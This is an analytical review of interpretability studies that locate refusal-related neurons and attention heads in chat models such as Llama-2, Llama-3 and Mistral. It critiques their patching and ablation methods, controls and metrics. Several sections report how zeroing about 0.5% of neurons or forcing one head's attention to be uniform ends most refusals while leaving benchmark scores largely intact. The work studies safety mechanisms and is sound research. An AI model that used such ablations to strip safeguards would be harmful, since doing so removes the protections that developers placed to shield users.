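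On BeaverTails and RedTeam, patching closed less of the safety gap for the base models than for the SFT models. One likely reason is that Chen and colleagues had selected the neurons by comparing the SFT and DPO versions. When they compared the base and DPO versions of Llama-2 instead, patching the base model closed about 90% of the gap on BeaverTails, up from 67%. The new neurons were less effective than the original ones when patched into the SFT model.

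As a control, the researchers patched 20,000 random neurons, with the same number in each layer as the safety neurons, and this had no effect on safety. The result rules out the possibility that patching in any 20,000 activations from the DPO model would work. But it is a weak test, because most neurons barely changed in training (in Llama-2, only 876 had a change score above 0.1), so patching random ones mostly replaces activations with nearly identical ones.

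The revised paper also reports patching components chosen by two removal-based methods, pruning and the SN-Tune method of Zhao and colleagues. According to Papernotes, the causal effects of these components were mostly between −10% and 30%. This doesn't show that the methods selected the wrong components, because they are meant to find parts that a model needs in order to refuse. Such a part may have the same activation before and after safety training, and then copying that activation changes nothing. Neuron B in the earlier three-neuron example was such a part.

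### What the neurons look like

In Llama-2 and Mistral, the safety neurons lie in many layers but mostly in the later ones. In Gemma they cluster in the first and last layers, which Chen and colleagues attribute to its different architecture.

To see which tokens each neuron promotes, Chen and colleagues multiplied its output vector by the matrix that turns the residual stream into logits, and listed the tokens with the highest scores. None of the top neurons in Llama-2 promoted words related to safety. One promoted words about food, another conjunctions and another closing brackets. Earlier work on GPT-2 had attributed DPO's effect on toxicity to a few neurons that promote toxic words, though *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024) attributes only part of the effect to such neurons. Chen and colleagues conclude that their safety neurons work in some more complex way, and say they don't know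 how.

Chen and colleagues' classifier predicts harmful answers from the activations of Llama-2's neurons at the last token of the prompt. With 1,500 safety neurons, its accuracy averaged 79.4% over four test sets, compared with 78.8% for 1,500 random neurons. The difference was larger with 150 neurons, at 77.8% against 75.0%. Random neurons therefore carry almost as much information about the coming answer, even though patching them has no effect. Wei and colleagues had found a similar gap between detecting harm and causing refusal when they probed attention heads.

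### Values computed by the aligned model

Patching gives limited evidence about where the safety mechanism is, because each activation depends on earlier computation in the network. A late neuron's activation copied from the DPO model therefore carries the effects of all earlier neurons in that model, including the 95% that were not selected.

Suppose safety training changes only one multiplier, in an early neuron P, and this raises P's activation on harmful prompts from 1 to 2. A later neuron Q activates only when P's activation exceeds 1.5, and it pushes the model toward refusal. Q's activation is then 0 in the SFT model and 3 in the DPO model. Q has a higher change score than P, and copying Q's activation alone makes the SFT model refuse. Yet Q's own multipliers are identical in the two models, because training changed only P.

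The experiment thus shows that a few percent of the neurons can deliver most of the effect of safety training to the rest of the network, but not that they could produce this effect without the DPO model running alongside. A stricter test would copy only the learned multipliers of the selected neurons and let the unaligned model compute its own activations. In the example, copying P's multiplier would be enough, while copying Q's would do nothing. Chen and colleagues acknowledge the practical limitation that their method needs an aligned model to supply the activations.

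The study applied (IA)³ only to the MLP layers, which further limits its conclusions. The three versions of each model have identical attention weights, so the experiment could not have detected a change to the attention heads. Copying the activations of all MLP neurons would also make the unaligned model behave exactly like the DPO model. Recovery must therefore reach 100% once enough neurons are copied, and the study's finding is how few are needed to get close.

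Developers usually train all of a model's weights, or add LoRA matrices, which often change attention as well. A neuron's incoming and outgoing weights may then differ between versions, so its change score would compare two neurons that are no longer equivalent. Chen and colleagues list this as a limitation and say the effect of full fine-tuning on safety neurons is unknown. They cite earlier evidence that DPO leaves many toxicity-related weights largely unchanged, which suggests the problem may be small.

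### Shared neurons and the "alignment tax"

Safety training often makes a model less helpful, an effect researchers call the alignment tax. Chen and colleagues looked for its cause by repeating the DPO stage with seven preference datasets covering safety, helpfulness, reasoning and extracting information from text. For each dataset, they ranked the neurons by how much each had changed. They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and near 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation between safety and helpfulness was above 0.95 in the revised version of the paper, according to Papernotes, and the correlations with reasoning were much lower.

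About 15,000 neurons ranked high for both safety and helpfulness. The researchers copied the activations of these neurons between a model trained for safety and one trained for helpfulness. With activations from the helpful model, the safe version of Llama-2 became 8.0 points more helpful on a reward model's scale, but its cost score worsened by 7.3 points. With activations from the safe model, the helpful version became 10.1 points safer and 2.3 points less helpful. Chen and colleagues conclude that the alignment tax arises because the two goals require different activations of the same neurons.

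The results fit that account, but they also fit a simpler one. These neurons carry much of the difference between the two models, so copying their activations should make either model behave more like the other, whatever the reason for the trade-off. If safety and helpfulness needed incompatible activations, the helpful model should also have lost about as much helpfulness when given the safe model's activations as the safe model gained from the reverse. In Llama-2 it lost less than a third as much, and in Mistral about an eighth (1.0 point against 8.1), while becoming much safer. It lost more than the safe model gained only in Gemma, in the 2024 figures. So at least in Llama-2 and Mistral, the shared neurons could take on the safety-trained values with little loss of helpfulness.

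### Stable across seeds, but across prompts?

Chen and colleagues trained five SFT and DPO models with different random seeds, which change the order of the training examples, for instance, and located the safety neurons in each. The overlap between the sets exceeded 95%, as did the rank correlations, and patching worked about equally well every time. They infer that the neurons are already present in the pretrained model and that safety training uses them.

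The method probably accounts for some of this stability. All five runs started from the same pretrained network, and (IA)³ can only scale its existing neurons up or down. A given percentage change in a multiplier also moves a strongly active neuron further than a weakly active one, so neurons with large activations are more likely to be identified in every run. That can't be the whole explanation, because it would also make the reasoning neurons resemble the safety neurons, and those two groups were much less alike than the safety neurons from different runs.

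Comparing seeds also doesn't test how the choice of prompts affects which neurons are selected. In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues selected neurons using several sets of prompts about safety, helpfulness and reasoning. Similar kinds of prompts led to neurons with similar effects when patched, and the safety prompts led to the most effective ones. But different neurons can have similar effects, just as Orgad and colleagues could end refusal by removing either of two very different sets of weights. For four other methods, Li and colleagues directly compared the parts located with different datasets and found only low to moderate overlap.

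## Removing rows and columns: safety-specific neurons in three chat models

Chen and colleagues' method finds safety neurons only in the MLP layers and requires comparing a model with its safety-trained version. Zhao and colleagues also searched the attention matrices, and they needed only the finished chat model and a list of harmful queries. In three chat models, removing about 0.5% of the weight matrices' rows and columns, which they call neurons, ended most refusals and barely lowered scores on two standard benchmarks.

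### Scoring by the change in a layer's output

The importance of a neuron N for a query x is the distance that the layer's output moves when N is gone:

Imp(N | x) = ‖h_without N(x) − h(x)‖

Here h(x) is the layer's normal output. A neuron is active on x if its score reaches a threshold ε, and a safety neuron has to be active on every query in the identification dataset X:

N_safe = { N : Imp(N | x) ≥ ε for all x in X }

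Zhao and colleagues used 200 harmful queries on subjects such as terrorism and self-harm. A neuron is excluded if its score falls short on even one query, so adding queries can only shrink the set. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the set shrank from 8,912 neurons with 10 queries to 2,329 with 200, but only to 2,314 with 800. They conclude that 200 queries are sufficient.

Those 2,329 rows and columns contain about 9.5 million weights, or 0.12% of the model. This fits the paper's statement that safety neurons make up 0.1% of the parameters. For the removal tests, however, the paper gives a figure of about 0.5% of neurons, which would be more than 5,000 in this model. Zhao and colleagues do not explain the difference.

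### Computing all the scores at once

Llama-3-8B has over a million such rows and columns, so removing them one at a time would take over a million runs per query. In the MLP, one ordinary run is enough to score them all. The MLP's output is the sum a_1 d_1 + a_2 d_2 + …, where a_i is the activation of hidden unit i and d_i is its weight vector in the down matrix. Removing unit i takes away exactly a_i d_i, so its score at one token is |a_i| × ‖d_i‖. Zeroing a unit's weights in the up matrix has the same effect as zeroing its weights in the down matrix, so an MLP neuron in the usual sense counts as two here, with identical scores.

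Over a whole prompt, the score becomes the norm of the unit's activations times the norm of its output vector. This equals the L2 norm of the Wanda scores of the unit's outgoing weights. Like Wanda, the score therefore doesn't show whether a component's effect on the layer's output changes the refusal.

The same shortcut works for the value matrix in the attention layer, but not for the query and key matrices, because their outputs pass through a nonlinear function that produces the attention weights. For these, Zhao and colleagues calculate how much removing a given column would change the attention weights, and use that in place of the change in the layer's output. They justify this by saying that the two changes are positively correlated.

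In the three-neuron layer from earlier, A scores 3 on the harmful prompt, B scores 2 × √2 ≈ 2.8 and C scores 4. C has the highest score even though it contributes nothing to refusal, and a threshold of 2.5 would classify all three as safety neurons. On the harmless prompt, A's score drops to 0, while B and C still score 2.8 and 4. Only comparing the two prompts distinguishes A from the others. Adding more harmful prompts would not help, since B and C pass the threshold on all of them.

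The leveling-off at 2,300 neurons is therefore weak evidence that the method has found safety neurons. A ranking can be stable and still be bad, as *Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, 2026) showed for rows of weight matrices. Ranking the rows of Llama-3.1-8B by average activation gave nearly the same order with 8 samples of text as with 128 (rank correlation 0.994). Yet zeroing the lowest-ranked 30% of rows raised the model's perplexity to about 140,000, compared with 98 for a ranking based on gradients.

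### What happened to refusals and benchmark scores

Zhao and colleagues tested the models with plain harmful requests from AdvBench, HarmBench and the English part of MultiJail, a multilingual set of jailbreak prompts. The table gives the average ASR over the three sets and accuracy on MMLU and GSM8K, all in percent.

| Model | Removed | Average ASR | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Nothing | 4.2 | 48.2 | 24.8 |
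| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Random neurons | 6.0 | 48.4 | 22.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | Safety neurons | 87.2 | 47.8 | 21.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Nothing | 19.0 | 65.3 | 75.9 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Random neurons | 21.9 | 63.2 | 73.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Safety neurons | 82.8 | 62.7 | 72.4 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Nothing | 36.7 | 59.2 | 43.6 |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Random neurons | 38.6 | 59.3 | 43.6 |
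| Mistral-7B-Instruct | Safety neurons | 86.5 | 58.5 | 42.1 |

Removing the safety neurons lowered the average score on the two benchmarks by only 0.7 to 1.2 points more than removing random neurons did. The effect on refusal is large in all three models, though Mistral's refusal rate had less room to fall because it already failed to refuse more than a third of the requests.

ASR rose unevenly as Zhao and colleagues removed more neurons. It jumped once they had removed about 0.1% of neurons in Mistral, 0.15% in Llama-3 and 0.3% in Llama-2. Refusals had largely broken down at 0.2%, 0.5% and 0.4%, respectively. They describe the safety mechanism as resilient but breakable.

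The mechanism may weaken gradually even though ASR jumps, because ASR measures only whether a model refused. If each removal slightly weakens the push toward refusal, ASR stays flat while the refusal words still have the highest logits, then rises steeply when they lose that lead on many prompts at about the same point. In the three-neuron layer, lowering the first number from 5 to 4.1 leaves the refusal in place, but lowering it to 4 ends it. Tracking the logits would show whether the decline was gradual.

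### Attention matrices and early layers

In Llama-2, 77% of the safety neurons belong to attention and 23% to the MLP. Zhao and colleagues find this plausible because attention mainly handles understanding, which a model needs to recognize the threat in a request, whereas the MLP mainly retrieves knowledge. Attention is overrepresented, since it supplies only about 36% of the rows and columns in the matrices that the method scores (query, key, value, up and down).

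The exact share means less because the scores have no common scale. A query or key column is scored by the change in attention weights and an MLP neuron by the change in an output vector, so a single threshold would compare different quantities. Li and colleagues, who later ran the released code, say it instead takes a fixed number of top scorers from each matrix. If so, a matrix contributes many safety neurons when the same neurons score highest from query to query, which may have nothing to do with safety. Wei and colleagues, who subtracted the weights important for utility, found a region more concentrated in the MLP.

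To find out which layers matter, Zhao and colleagues removed the safety neurons cumulatively from either end of the network. When they started at the input, refusal had almost completely broken down after about a third of the layers in Llama-2 and Mistral, and after half in Llama-3. When they started at the output, it broke down only once nearly all the safety neurons were gone, which suggests that refusal depends more on the early neurons than the late ones.

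This is good evidence that the early neurons matter more, but not for the paper's claim that safety is "handled" there. Any change to an early layer passes through all the later ones and can disturb what they do. The paper gives no benchmark scores for these partial removals and no comparison with random neurons from the same early layers, so it is hard to know how much of the effect is specific to refusal.

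### Different neurons for different languages?

Zhao and colleagues repeated the search with harmful queries in English, Italian, Chinese, Thai and Vietnamese. They measured overlap as the share of one language's safety neurons that were also safety neurons for another language, and it was usually below 30%. They infer that safety does not transfer between languages, which would explain why a model trained to refuse in English can still be unsafe in Thai.

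A simpler explanation is that the score also picks out neurons that process a particular language. Zhao and several of the same colleagues first used the score in *How do Large Language Models Handle Multilingualism?* (2024), where they ran it on ordinary text in one language and called the neurons that were important for every document "language-specific". Running it on harmful Thai queries should therefore find many neurons that process Thai, whatever the queries are about. Even a 10% overlap would also be 20 times the chance level, since two random sets of 0.5% of the neurons would share about 0.5% of their members.

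Later studies have found more sharing between languages. *Who Transfers Safety?* (2026) contrasts activations to find safety neurons in each language, checks their causal effect, and treats those that a language shares with English as a bridge between the two. According to the literature review in *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026), other researchers extracted a single refusal direction from a model's activations on English text and found that it also works in 14 other languages. The paper's own results suggest that this holds only in architectures that represent safety and language identity fairly separately. Languages can share a direction even if their safety neurons overlap little, because different rows and columns can push the residual stream the same way.

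### What should the random neurons have been?

Zhao and colleagues wanted to verify that the neurons they identified are exclusively responsible for safety. The random control rules out one alternative, that removing any 0.5% of the neurons would end refusal. But the method selects only neurons with a large effect on their layer's output, while a random sample will consist mostly of neurons with a small effect. The two sets probably also differ in location. Zhao and colleagues matched the number of neurons but don't mention matching them by layer or matrix, and a random sample from Llama-2 would come mostly from the MLP.

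A stronger control would remove neurons that are equally important on harmless text. Zhao and colleagues could have used the "foundation neurons" they identified for RSN-Tune, a fine-tuning method they propose in the same paper. They found these neurons, which the model needs for text in general, by running the search on Wikipedia articles. They do not report how removing them affects refusal. They say that too few safety neurons lay outside the foundation set for RSN-Tune to preserve safety completely, so the two sets must overlap considerably.

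Li and colleagues found the same entanglement with ten identification datasets. The regions this method identified had an IoU of 0.48 to 0.62, depending on the model. Excluding neurons that also scored high on harmless queries lowered the IoU to between 0.14 and 0.19. It could fall like this only if the neurons common to all ten regions were more likely than the rest to be important on harmless queries.

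Newer studies include the comparison when they search for neurons or when they remove them. Eswar and colleagues score rows by the difference between matched harmful and benign prompts, reasoning that a single prompt would turn up neurons that merely process it. They also take their random rows from the same layers as the selected ones. *Perturbation Probing* (2026), a study of Qwen3-4B, uses random neurons from the same layers and another set from early layers for comparison. Neither set had much effect on the model's preference for refusing.

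In *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied a stricter test to ten models that accept both images and text. Instead of zeroing neurons, they used mean ablation with averages from harmless queries, which leaves a neuron like B unchanged. They then kept only neurons whose effect on refusal clearly exceeded that of 300 control neurons with a similar distribution over the layers. About 88 neurons per model passed, and ablating them together lowered refusal by 9 to 33 percentage points on prompts like those used in the search. Zhao and colleagues saw drops of 50 to 83 points, but the models, the units and the number of neurons all differ, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the stricter test.

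The benchmark scores are the best evidence against the objection that the safety neurons are simply the model's most important general-purpose neurons. If they were, removing them should have ruined its performance, as happened when Wei and colleagues removed the top safety weights from the same Llama-2 model without excluding those needed for utility. Here MMLU fell by less than 3 points in every model. GSM8K is the stronger test of the two because a model normally has to write out several steps to solve its problems, so one that could produce only gibberish would score close to zero.

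The ASR figures are less reliable because they come from a keyword search. Li and colleagues compared keyword matching with a human judge on answers from unmodified models, using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. Kappa was 0.93 for Llama-2 but only 0.76 for Llama-3, while a GPT-4 judge reached 0.98 and 0.88. Keyword matching could do worse on a model with parts removed, which may give unusual evasive or confused answers. A rise from 4% to 87% is too large to be mostly an artifact of the keyword search if the model still solves arithmetic problems, but the share of harmful answers could be well below 87%.

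Two benchmarks also cover little of what a chat model does, and neither tests long answers, conversation or languages other than English. Refusal might also be more fragile than answering exam questions, so that removing some general-purpose neurons disrupts refusal but not exam performance. The neurons would then be necessary for refusal without being specific to it. Removing an equal number of foundation neurons would help settle this. If refusals again fell sharply while the benchmark scores barely changed, the search on harmful queries would have found nothing specific to safety.

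## Attention heads: one head in Llama-2 and mixed results in newer models

Zhao and colleagues found most of Llama-2's safety neurons in the attention matrices by scoring single rows and columns. Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024) instead treated each attention head as one unit in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*. They report that disabling a single head in Llama-2-7B-chat raised the attack success rate from 0.04 to 0.64 while changing about 0.006% of the model's weights. The result depends heavily on how they disabled the head. In newer models, researchers have mostly had to remove many more heads to weaken refusal, or have found no head that refusal depends on.

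### Ships: how far a prediction moves without a head

The Safety Head ImPortant Score, or Ships, looks only at the model's prediction for the first token of its answer. Let p(v) be the probability of token v after a harmful query q, and p′(v) the probability of the same token once the experimenter has disabled head h. Ships is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

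Ships(q, h) = Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / p′(v) )

The sum runs over all tokens in the vocabulary, and the score is zero if disabling the head changes nothing.

Suppose a model opens its answer with "Sorry" with probability 0.90, with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.05 and with "Sure" with probability 0.05. Disabling one head lowers the probability of "Sorry" to 0.50 and raises that of "Sure" to 0.45. Disabling another also lowers "Sorry" to 0.50, but raises "I" to 0.45 instead. Both heads have a Ships score of 0.42, but only disabling the first makes the model more likely to comply, because disabling the second shifts probability from one refusal to another.

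Zhou and colleagues defend the score by arguing that models refuse very different queries in nearly the same words and that most heads are redundant, so any departure from the usual refusal probably leads toward compliance. They tested this by disabling the top-scoring head and letting the model write full answers.

### Two ways to disable a head

Zhou and colleagues interfered separately with the two steps of a head's work, weighting the token positions and passing on the values found there.

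The first method, "undifferentiated attention", shrinks the head's query or key matrix to almost nothing. The head's comparison scores are then all close to zero, so it attends equally to every visible position. At the tenth token, for example, each of the ten visible positions gets a weight of one tenth. The head still produces an output, but it can no longer favor some positions over others.

In the second, "scaling contribution", Zhou and colleagues shrink the value matrix instead. The head attends to the same positions as before, but its output is almost zero. They show in an appendix that this is effectively the same as ordinary zero ablation.

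### Choosing heads for one prompt or for a whole dataset

For their main result, Zhou and colleagues computed Ships separately for each harmful query and disabled the highest-scoring head, so the "one head" could differ between queries. They used queries from AdvBench, JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct. Disabling the head by making its attention uniform raised average ASR from 0.04 to 0.64 in Llama-2-7B-chat and from 0.27 to 0.55 in Vicuna-7B, another chat model built on Llama-2-7B.

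To find heads that matter for all queries, they devised a dataset version of the score. They collect the top layer's activations for every harmful query into a matrix M and apply SVD. Let U hold the first few left singular vectors for the intact model and U′ those for the model without the head. The two sets of vectors span two subspaces, and the principal angles φ₁, φ₂, … measure how far these are from coinciding:

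cos φ_r = the r-th singular value of UᵀU′

The dataset score is the sum of these angles. For example, two planes that share a line and are tilted 30° from each other have principal angles of 0° and 30°, so their score is 30°.

This score measures refusal less directly than the first one. The paper gives M one row per query, so a left singular vector holds one number per query and describes how the activations vary across the dataset. A head scores high if disabling it changes that pattern, whether or not the model still refuses. Like the score of Zhao and colleagues, it uses only harmful queries, so it can pick out heads that matter for text in general.

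Sahara, short for Safety Attention Head AttRibution Algorithm, extends the search to groups of heads. It starts with an empty group, tries adding each head, keeps the one that gives the highest dataset score together with those already chosen, and repeats. This greedy search can miss two heads that matter only in combination, but Zhou and colleagues report that it takes 6 GPU hours, compared with an estimated 850 for methods that have to generate full answers for every head.

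They also disabled each of the 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-chat in turn, by making its attention uniform, and measured the attack success rate (ASR) directly. Most heads made almost no difference, but the same few mattered on both JailbreakBench and Malicious Instruct, and one in an early layer stood out. Disabling the head selected by the dataset score raised ASR by 0.58 and 0.63 on the two datasets. Disabling three heads raised it by 0.68 and 0.72, but disabling more gave smaller gains because the model began to write nonsense.

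### How solid is the rise in ASR?

Gibberish is less likely to be counted as a successful attack here than in the study by Wei and colleagues, because Zhou and colleagues read outputs of the modified models, extended their list of refusal phrases to about 40, and counted very short or repetitive answers as failures. A fluent but irrelevant answer would still count as a success.

The prompt format matters more. The figures of 0.04 and 0.64 come from a bare layout with the labels "Query" and "Answer", no system prompt, and none of the chat formatting used to train Llama-2. Zhou and colleagues chose it because a system prompt itself adds safety. The right one made even base models refuse nearly all harmful queries. With Llama-2's official format and a short system prompt, ASR was 0 before they disabled the head and a little over 0.3 afterward. That is still a large effect for one head, but about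 half the increase seen with the bare layout.

The 0.006% appears to count only the weights the edit changes, roughly one of the head's four matrices. The whole head has about 2 million weights, or 0.03% of the model. Zhou and colleagues compare their edits with earlier ones that changed 3% to 5% of the weights, and conclude that they have located safety far more precisely. But the size of an edit doesn't reliably indicate the size of the mechanism it disturbs, especially in an early layer.

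### Uniform attention ends refusals, zeroing mostly does not

The table gives the average rise in ASR over groups of one to five heads. Zhou and colleagues selected the heads separately for each way of disabling them.

| Model | Heads chosen for | Method | Malicious Instruct | JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-chat | The whole dataset | Uniform attention | +0.68 | +0.63 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | The whole dataset | Output near zero | +0.02 | +0.00 |
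| Llama-2-7B-chat | Each prompt | Uniform attention | +0.46 | +0.50 |
| Llama-2-7B-chat | Each prompt | Output near zero | +0.22 | +0.30 |
| Vicuna-7B | The whole dataset | Uniform attention | +0.11 | +0.33 |
| Vicuna-7B | The whole dataset | Output near zero | +0.13 | +0.08 |
| Vicuna-7B | Each prompt | Uniform attention | +0.20 | +0.33 |
| Vicuna-7B | Each prompt | Output near zero | +0.15 | +0.10 |

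For heads chosen on the whole dataset, the contrast in Llama-2 is very large. The two methods' ten highest-ranked heads also barely overlap.

Zeroing heads does raise the attack success rate (ASR) when the heads are chosen separately for each prompt. Zeroing one head raises ASR by only 0.07 and 0.03, but zeroing five raises it by 0.28 and 0.44. Some of this increase may come from selection, since the search picks from over a thousand heads and uses the same prompts as the test. In Vicuna, the gap between the methods is small on Malicious Instruct and wider on JailbreakBench, so the sharp contrast appears in only one model.

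Zhou and colleagues think that safety heads extract the features that mark a query as harmful, and that a head with uniform attention can't pick these out, so the model doesn't recognize the query as harmful. They think zeroing a head has little effect because language models have many redundant parameters, so the head's influence can persist after its removal. In their view, zeroing therefore makes some safety heads look unimportant.

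This explanation has a gap. A head whose output is zero passes on no information, about harm or anything else. If other parts of the model can compensate for that, they should also be able to compensate for a head that attends uniformly, provided that uniform attention only removes information. (An exception would be a backup that activates only when the head's output is zero, a form of self-repair.) More likely, uniform attention also adds something to the head's output.

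Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, separate these two effects. Deletion removes the information a component carried about the input. Spoofing adds false information, which makes the model treat the input as a different one or puts the network in a state that never occurred in training. To estimate the share of each, they replace a component's output with the constant that does the least damage, so that the remaining damage comes mostly from deletion. They tested this on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to work out which of two people receives something. For the median component, the least damaging constant caused 11% of the damage from zeroing and 33% of the damage from mean ablation. Most of the measured importance was therefore due to spoofing. They did not test uniform attention, but the same objection applies to it.

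### How a quiet head can become a loud one

Attention heads could be vulnerable to this because they can be dormant on some kinds of text. *Active-Dormant Attention Heads* (2024) describes a head in the base version of Llama-2-7B that is active on computer code and dormant on Wikipedia text. A dormant head directs nearly all its attention to one position, usually the first token, whose value vector is close to zero, so the head's output is also close to zero. *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs* (2025) summarizes this work as finding that zeroing such a head leaves the model's loss unchanged on text where the head is dormant.

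Suppose a dormant head sees four tokens and gives the first a weight of 0.97 and the other three 0.01 each. Along some direction in the residual stream, the first token's value is 0 and the others' values are 10. The head's normal output is 3 × 0.01 × 10 = 0.3. Zeroing the head changes this to 0, which would have little effect on later layers. Ablating it with uniform attention raises the output to 3 × 0.25 × 10 = 7.5, or 25 times the normal amount, so this "ablation" activates a head that had contributed almost nothing.

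Zhou and colleagues do not report whether their top head is dormant on harmful queries, so this is a conjecture. Dormancy would explain why zeroing the head has a weak effect and why the two rankings barely overlap, since the uniform-attention method would rank dormant heads with large value vectors highly, while zeroing would favor heads that already contribute a lot.

The modified model also shows signs of confusion, not just a loss of caution. When Zhou and colleagues disabled the head and added a long system prompt demanding harmless answers, the model in some selected examples neither refused nor complied, but repeated part of the system prompt. The damage is not general, though, since accuracy on five standard question-answering tasks fell only slightly. To judge that drop, they mainly compared the model with one pruned using Wanda or a similar method, which is a lenient standard.

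The inserted signal might still be informative about refusal. Perhaps later layers use this head's output to detect harmful queries, and a uniform average affects them as the output for a harmless query would. Changing the head's output could then switch refusal off, even though refusal does not need the head. Resample ablation could test this by replacing the head's output with its output on a matched harmless query, which, unlike a uniform average, is a value the head actually produces.

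### Attention matrices from before safety training

Another experiment by Zhou and colleagues bears on where safety training takes effect. They replaced all the aligned model's attention matrices with those of the base model and kept everything else. The hybrid refused nearly as well as the aligned model.

Refusal can therefore work largely without the changes that safety training made to the attention layers. This is consistent with the work of Chen and colleagues, who trained models to be safer by adjusting only the MLP layers. Attention may still be important for refusal, because the base model's heads still had to carry information about the query to the position where the answer starts.

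The safety heads of Llama-2-7B-chat and Vicuna-7B also overlap considerably under either method. Zhou and colleagues conclude from both results that the safety role of attention comes mainly from pretraining. But the overlap could also arise because both models inherit their heads from Llama-2-7B. If forcing a head to attend uniformly disrupts one model, it would probably disrupt the other, whatever the head normally does.

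### Larger groups of heads in newer models

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, used plain zeroing and needed far more heads. They scored heads by means of the refusal direction r, the difference between a model's average residual-stream vectors on harmful and harmless prompts. If O_h is what head h adds to the residual stream at the last token of the prompt, its score is

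s_h = |O_h · r| / ‖r‖

which is the length of the head's contribution along that direction. Like SNIP as Wei and colleagues used it, the score discards the sign.

Huang and colleagues zeroed the top-scoring heads for each of 50 AdvBench prompts in two Llama and two Qwen chat models. Llama Guard 3, a model trained to recognize harmful text, judged the answers. Zeroing around 50 of roughly 1,000 heads substantially raised the share of harmful answers, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct then wrote detailed replies to requests it had refused. Much the same heads scored highest for every prompt. They were mostly in the middle and upper layers, whereas the head that Zhou and colleagues found was near the input.

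In Llama-2-7B, 50 heads hold about 105 million weights, or 1.6% of the model. That is much closer to the 2% to 3% that Wei and colleagues removed than to 0.006%. It is a small minority of the heads, as the paper's title suggests, but hardly a single switch. (The title refers to the authors' remedy, which is to drop heads at random during training.)

Besides weakening refusal, removing more heads made Qwen-7B-Chat increasingly reply that it was sorry but did not understand the question. Such replies made up 4% of its answers with 100 heads removed, 36% with 150 and 46% with 200. With 200 removed, the tested models' outputs were generally too short or incoherent to use. A keyword search would have counted the apologies as refusals, making safety appear to have recovered.

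Patching gives stronger evidence that particular heads carry the signal. *From Detection to Refusal* (2026) distinguishes "detection" heads, which respond to harmful content, from "refusal" heads, which write along the refusal direction. The experimenters swapped only the detection heads' output between paired harmful and neutral prompts. In five of six models, putting the neutral output into harmful prompts lowered the refusal heads' contribution by 20% to 35% of the gap between the two kinds of prompt. Putting the harmful output into neutral prompts raised it by 39% to 71% of the gap.

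The heads produce both outputs in normal use, so an unnatural signal is a much less likely explanation here. The lower figures for removal suggest that the refusal heads also get information about harm from elsewhere. However, the experiment measured the refusal heads' contribution to an internal direction, and a 20% to 35% drop in that contribution might not change any of the model's answers.

Whether attention heads matter may depend on how developers train the model. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, trained Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B to refuse in three ways: by imitating good answers, by imitating answers that first reason about safety, and by a preference method called ORPO. In Llama, a single head had the largest effect after plain imitation, while MLP layers had the largest effect after the other two. In Gemma, plain imitation and ORPO spread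 the effect evenly over all the components tested. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, because ORPO needs pairs of answers and so used a different, smaller training set. Even so, the safety heads found in one chat model may not play the same role in another with the same architecture.

### Heads that suppress refusal

The dominant head in Nguyen and colleagues' Llama models worked against refusal. Its effect was −0.33 after plain imitation, −0.20 after training with reasoning and −0.15 after ORPO. A head like this would count as a safety head under scores that ignore the sign of the effect, such as Ships and the one that Huang and colleagues used.

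Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, set out to find such heads in reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. They trained a linear probe to predict from the model's internal vector whether it would refuse, and applied the probe at each position in the chain. In several poorly aligned models, the predicted chance of refusal rose, stayed high through most of the reasoning, and then fell sharply over the last few tokens before the answer. The models had apparently detected that the request was harmful but complied anyway.

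Since those last tokens are a fixed closing formula, Yin and colleagues reasoned that the drop must come from information that heads fetch from earlier positions. To find the heads responsible, they fed each head's output at the drop to the probe on its own:

s = w · Δh + b

Here Δh is what the head alone adds to the residual stream, and w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. Most heads scored near neutral, but a few, mainly in deeper layers, pushed strongly against refusal. Yin and colleagues call these refusal suppression heads.

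Zeroing the suppression heads made the models safer. The paper reports that removing 3% of the heads brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10%, and that the probe's refusal score more than doubled when 10% were removed. The wording doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all heads or of the suppression heads. For comparison, two unmodified models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had ASRs of 31% and 32% on JailbreakBench.

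Removing heads can lower ASR by damaging the model rather than making it safer, because the judge, Llama Guard 4, counts only harmful text as a success and so treats rambling as safe. To limit this problem, Yin and colleagues rescaled the remaining output to keep its size stable and measured ASR only for the smaller removals, since larger ones could make the text incoherent. But the benchmark scores in their main results are for models they retrained by another method, so those scores don't show whether removing heads damages the model. The rise in the refusal score is some independent evidence of a real effect, but the probe was trained on AdvBench refusals and ordinary chat, which differ in topic as well as in outcome, so the score may partly reflect topic.

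If the result holds, an intact model's refusal rate depends on the balance between heads that promote refusal and heads that suppress it. Removing a group containing both kinds could then raise the refusal rate, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

### Searches that found no necessary head

Several recent studies removed candidate heads with almost no effect on refusal. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, zeroed each head of Qwen2.5-1.5B one at a time and found refusal unchanged. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, selected heads by a different criterion from Ships and zeroed up to 20 at once in Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B. This eliminated at most one of the 39 to 50 refusals in each model.

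Swapping activations gives similar results for single heads. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) replaced the outputs of individual heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. This reversed none of 10 refusals of harmful requests and at most 3 of 49 mistaken refusals of harmless ones. They conclude that refusal is distributed over late heads that differ with the task.

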